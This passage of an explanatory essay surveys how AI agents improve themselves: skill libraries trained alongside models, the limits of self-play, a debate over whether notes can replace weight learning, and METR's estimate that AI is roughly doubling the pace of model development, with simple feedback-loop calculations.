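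For agents, the difference between new abilities and more reliable old ones matters less than the dispute suggests. In the earlier example of a five-step task, the model got each step right 30% of the time and needed about 410 attempts for one complete success. If training raises its success rate on each step to 80%, it needs about three. Its chance of producing a skill within four attempts rises from 1% to 80%, although it could already do each step some of the time. Training that only makes good steps more frequent can therefore raise a plateau, and the effect is larger for longer tasks.

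### Training the model together with its library

Hou and colleagues describe three systems that combine reinforcement learning with a skill library. SkillRL improves the model and the library together, so task rewards also guide which skills the library gains or revises. SAGE also uses task rewards to train an agent to acquire, store and reuse skills. SKILL0 builds up skills outside the model, then uses a curriculum to train them into the weights.

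Joint training could fix problems that better skill files alone would not. In Liu and colleagues' largest libraries, for example, agents opened only 27% of the skills they needed. If training raised that share to 80% and changed nothing else, the same library would provide roughly three times the benefit. Moving skills from files into weights, as SKILL0 does, would also shorten the list the agent has to search.

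The cause of a plateau is harder to find when the model and the skill library change at once. Researchers would need to test the original and the trained model, each with and without the final library. If the trained model does just as well without the library, the skills are either encoded in its weights or no longer useful. If the original model gains nothing from the library, the skills may work only for the model that was trained alongside them.

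Researchers also have no settled rule for which abilities to train into the model and which to keep in files. Hou and colleagues suggest training in the abilities that an agent uses often and across many tasks, and keeping specific or unstable ones in files. Knowledge of a tool that changes every month, for example, is better kept in a file, which takes seconds to edit. They say that researchers have not yet systematically studied how to coordinate updates to the model and the harness.

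### Why self-play stalls

In self-play, a model generates its own problems or opponents and trains on the results. The program AlphaZero learned board games this way, starting from random play and reaching expert level. The rules of the game determined every winner, and its opponent improved as fast as it did, but language models lack both advantages on most tasks.

When no checker is available, a model's most common answer can stand in for the correct one. TTRL, a method in Hou and colleagues' survey, samples many answers to a question and rewards those that match the most common one. Suppose that for 60 out of 100 questions, the right answer is the most common, appearing in 60% of attempts. For another 20, it appears in 30% of attempts, but a particular wrong answer is more common. For the last 20, it never appears. The model starts with 42% accuracy. If training on one question doesn't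 help with the others, accuracy rises to 60% and stops there, because the model now always gives the answer that was most common at the start. It therefore always fails the 20 questions it used to get right 30% of the time. With a perfect checker, it could reach 80%.

Experiments show much the same pattern. Song and colleagues retrained models on the models' own accepted answers, and filtering soon stopped helping. A system can also run out of proposals, as Dineen and colleagues' self-play system did early in training.

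A reliable checker removes the cause of the first stall but not of the second. DeepMind's AdA got its rewards from a simulator, yet its novelty still began to level off. Many useful tasks also have no checker. Hou and colleagues list writing, consulting and long-term planning among the tasks whose results a program can't simply verify.

### Whether text can stand in for learning in the weights

Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that agents can't replace learning in the weights with better notes, an option that might otherwise be better if retraining is risky and self-play stalls. Byrnes distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. In Byrnes's view, no system of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert, and no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

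Byrnes's main example is a thought experiment. Developers remove every trace of linear algebra from a model's training data, then put textbooks on the subject into its input. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books, for these reasons:

1. The concepts build on each other. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices.
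2. A model processes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces each token. Each layer can build only on the ones below it, so the number of layers limits how long a chain of new concepts the model can work through.
3. Writing down intermediate thoughts doesn't help, because the model reads its own notes with the same weights, which still lack the concepts. To such a model, the notes are just more pages of an unintelligible textbook.

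A human student's brain changes as she reads, so a page that made no sense in the first week may be clear a month later.

In the comments on the essay, Alex disputed the third step. Alex argued that a model could write an explanation of matrices suited to what it already understands. Its early layers could then take in the explanation quickly, leaving the later layers free for the next concept. Reinforcement learning could reward models for writing such explanations and for noticing when one isn't working. Alex agreed that current models are bad at this, but doubted that automating AI research requires it, because the fields involved already have well-developed concepts. Byrnes replied that good textbooks already contain good explanations, so another one would not change much.

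Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes wrote. Schuurmans's theorem shows that a frozen model with unlimited notes can carry out any computation. Byrnes accepts this but considers it irrelevant in practice, because a model can simulate a program without understanding it. The later disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture shows that models can go beyond known results. It is weaker evidence about new concepts, because the problem uses terms that appear throughout the training data. Researchers could test Byrnes's argument on small models. If it is correct, adding layers should allow longer chains of unfamiliar concepts, but adding notes should not.

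The case for text is stronger when the claim is more modest. *When Memories Get Good*, another essay on LessWrong, argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the agent would write a few short memories that always stay in its input, and longer documentation that it can look up. In the essay's example, the context window holds a million tokens and a task needs 500,000. If the agent adds 10,000 tokens of memories a day, the window fills up after 50 days, and at 1,000 a day it fills up after 500. By then, developers will probably have released a better model, which can take over the memories and compress them.

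The essay also suggests a way to train models to write better notes. Several new copies of the model would attempt further tasks with the notes, and the reward would depend on their combined score, with a penalty for length. Most of these tasks would resemble the first, but about a tenth would be unrelated, so that the model learns when to ignore a note. The proposal is untested, but it addresses a weakness in the skills that agents write for themselves, which often leave out important steps.

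Longer windows would reduce the need for summaries. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens hold at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, and ten billion hold about eight months of round-the-clock work, or roughly three years of eight-hour days. If text and audio are enough, about 40 million tokens might cover several months of experience. These estimates don't measure how well the model can use what fits in the window.

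Some methods fall between the two positions by turning context into weight changes while the model is in use. NVIDIA reports that one of them, TTT-E2E, kept improving with longer contexts, with no sign of a limit, in tests on models with 3 billion weights. Doc-to-LoRA, from Sakana AI, trains a second network to convert a document into a small add-on for the model. When a commenter raised Doc-to-LoRA, Byrnes replied that it still falls short of what he means by continual learning.

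The two essays disagree less than they seem to. *When Memories Get Good* proposes using text to store facts about a particular job, such as a company's preferred language, and leaves gains in intelligence to the next model. Byrnes is asking about those gains. Better memory may be enough for an agent that has levelled off because it lacks information about its surroundings, but one that has levelled off because it can't form the ideas a task requires probably needs its weights changed.

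### A succession of models

In practice, developers change the weights by releasing new models every few months. An agent's library can survive the switch, as the 37 checked skills did when Shang and colleagues gave them to other models. Each model may have its own ceiling, but an agent that switches models is bound only by the latest one's. Successive ceilings may still level off if the increases between them shrink fast enough.

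Developers now use AI to build the next model, so part of this succession resembles an agent that improves itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look so far at how much that matters. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's summary of the figures, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

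METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that figure is right, the pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But compute still grew, so AI has been speeding up a process that also depends on a rising supply of chips.

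The estimate varies with the method, from 1.1 to 2.9, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Unreleased models are an important part of the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with steady progress before and after it. Scores on some benchmarks are close to the maximum, which makes further progress harder to measure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the most important finding here, that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration.

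### How strong the feedback is

A doubled pace implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from growth in training compute, at rate g_c, and from better algorithms, at rate g_a. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve s times as fast to double the total:

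g_c + s·g_a = 2(g_c + g_a), so s = 2 + g_c/g_a

If compute grew as fast as algorithms improved, s would be 3, and if it grew half as fast, s would be 2.5. Cotra puts s at about 2.5 to 3. Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by a factor of s². Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra arrives at a factor of 4 to 9, then raises it to about 10 because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff estimate a boost of about 12.

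The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. Reaching s = 2.5 requires 3.7 times as much labour if the rate grows as labour to the power 0.7, and 21 times as much if the power is 0.3. The agreement with the staff's own estimate is encouraging, but a calculation this sensitive to its assumptions could have matched many estimates.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces more capable models. Davidson considers the first link much stronger than before. The second link may still weaken, because even if the pace of research doubles once without running short of computing power, the next doubling might not go as smoothly. Some new algorithms may also emerge only at larger training scales.

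A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose that, with compute held fixed, each gain in capability leads to another gain r times as large. The total gain is then

g + rg + r²g + … = g/(1 − r) for r < 1

If r is 0.8, progress levels off at five times the first gain, and if r is 0.95, at twenty times. If r is 1 or more, it never levels off. After five rounds, the totals for r = 0.95 and r = 1.05 are 4.5 and 5.5 times the first gain, a gap much narrower than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. A year of faster progress could therefore be followed by either a plateau or growth that keeps accelerating. In reality, r may also change between generations.

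Benchmarks may overstate how useful the models are for this work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of task horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates predicted. This is evidence against simple extrapolation from benchmarks, but models can speed up the people running long projects without being able to finish those projects alone.

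People still do several jobs in the loop that an isolated agent would have to do itself. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers saw signs that this could change soon. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running well-specified experiments but remains much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. Companies also spend billions of dollars a year on training data, much of which contains knowledge from outside the models.
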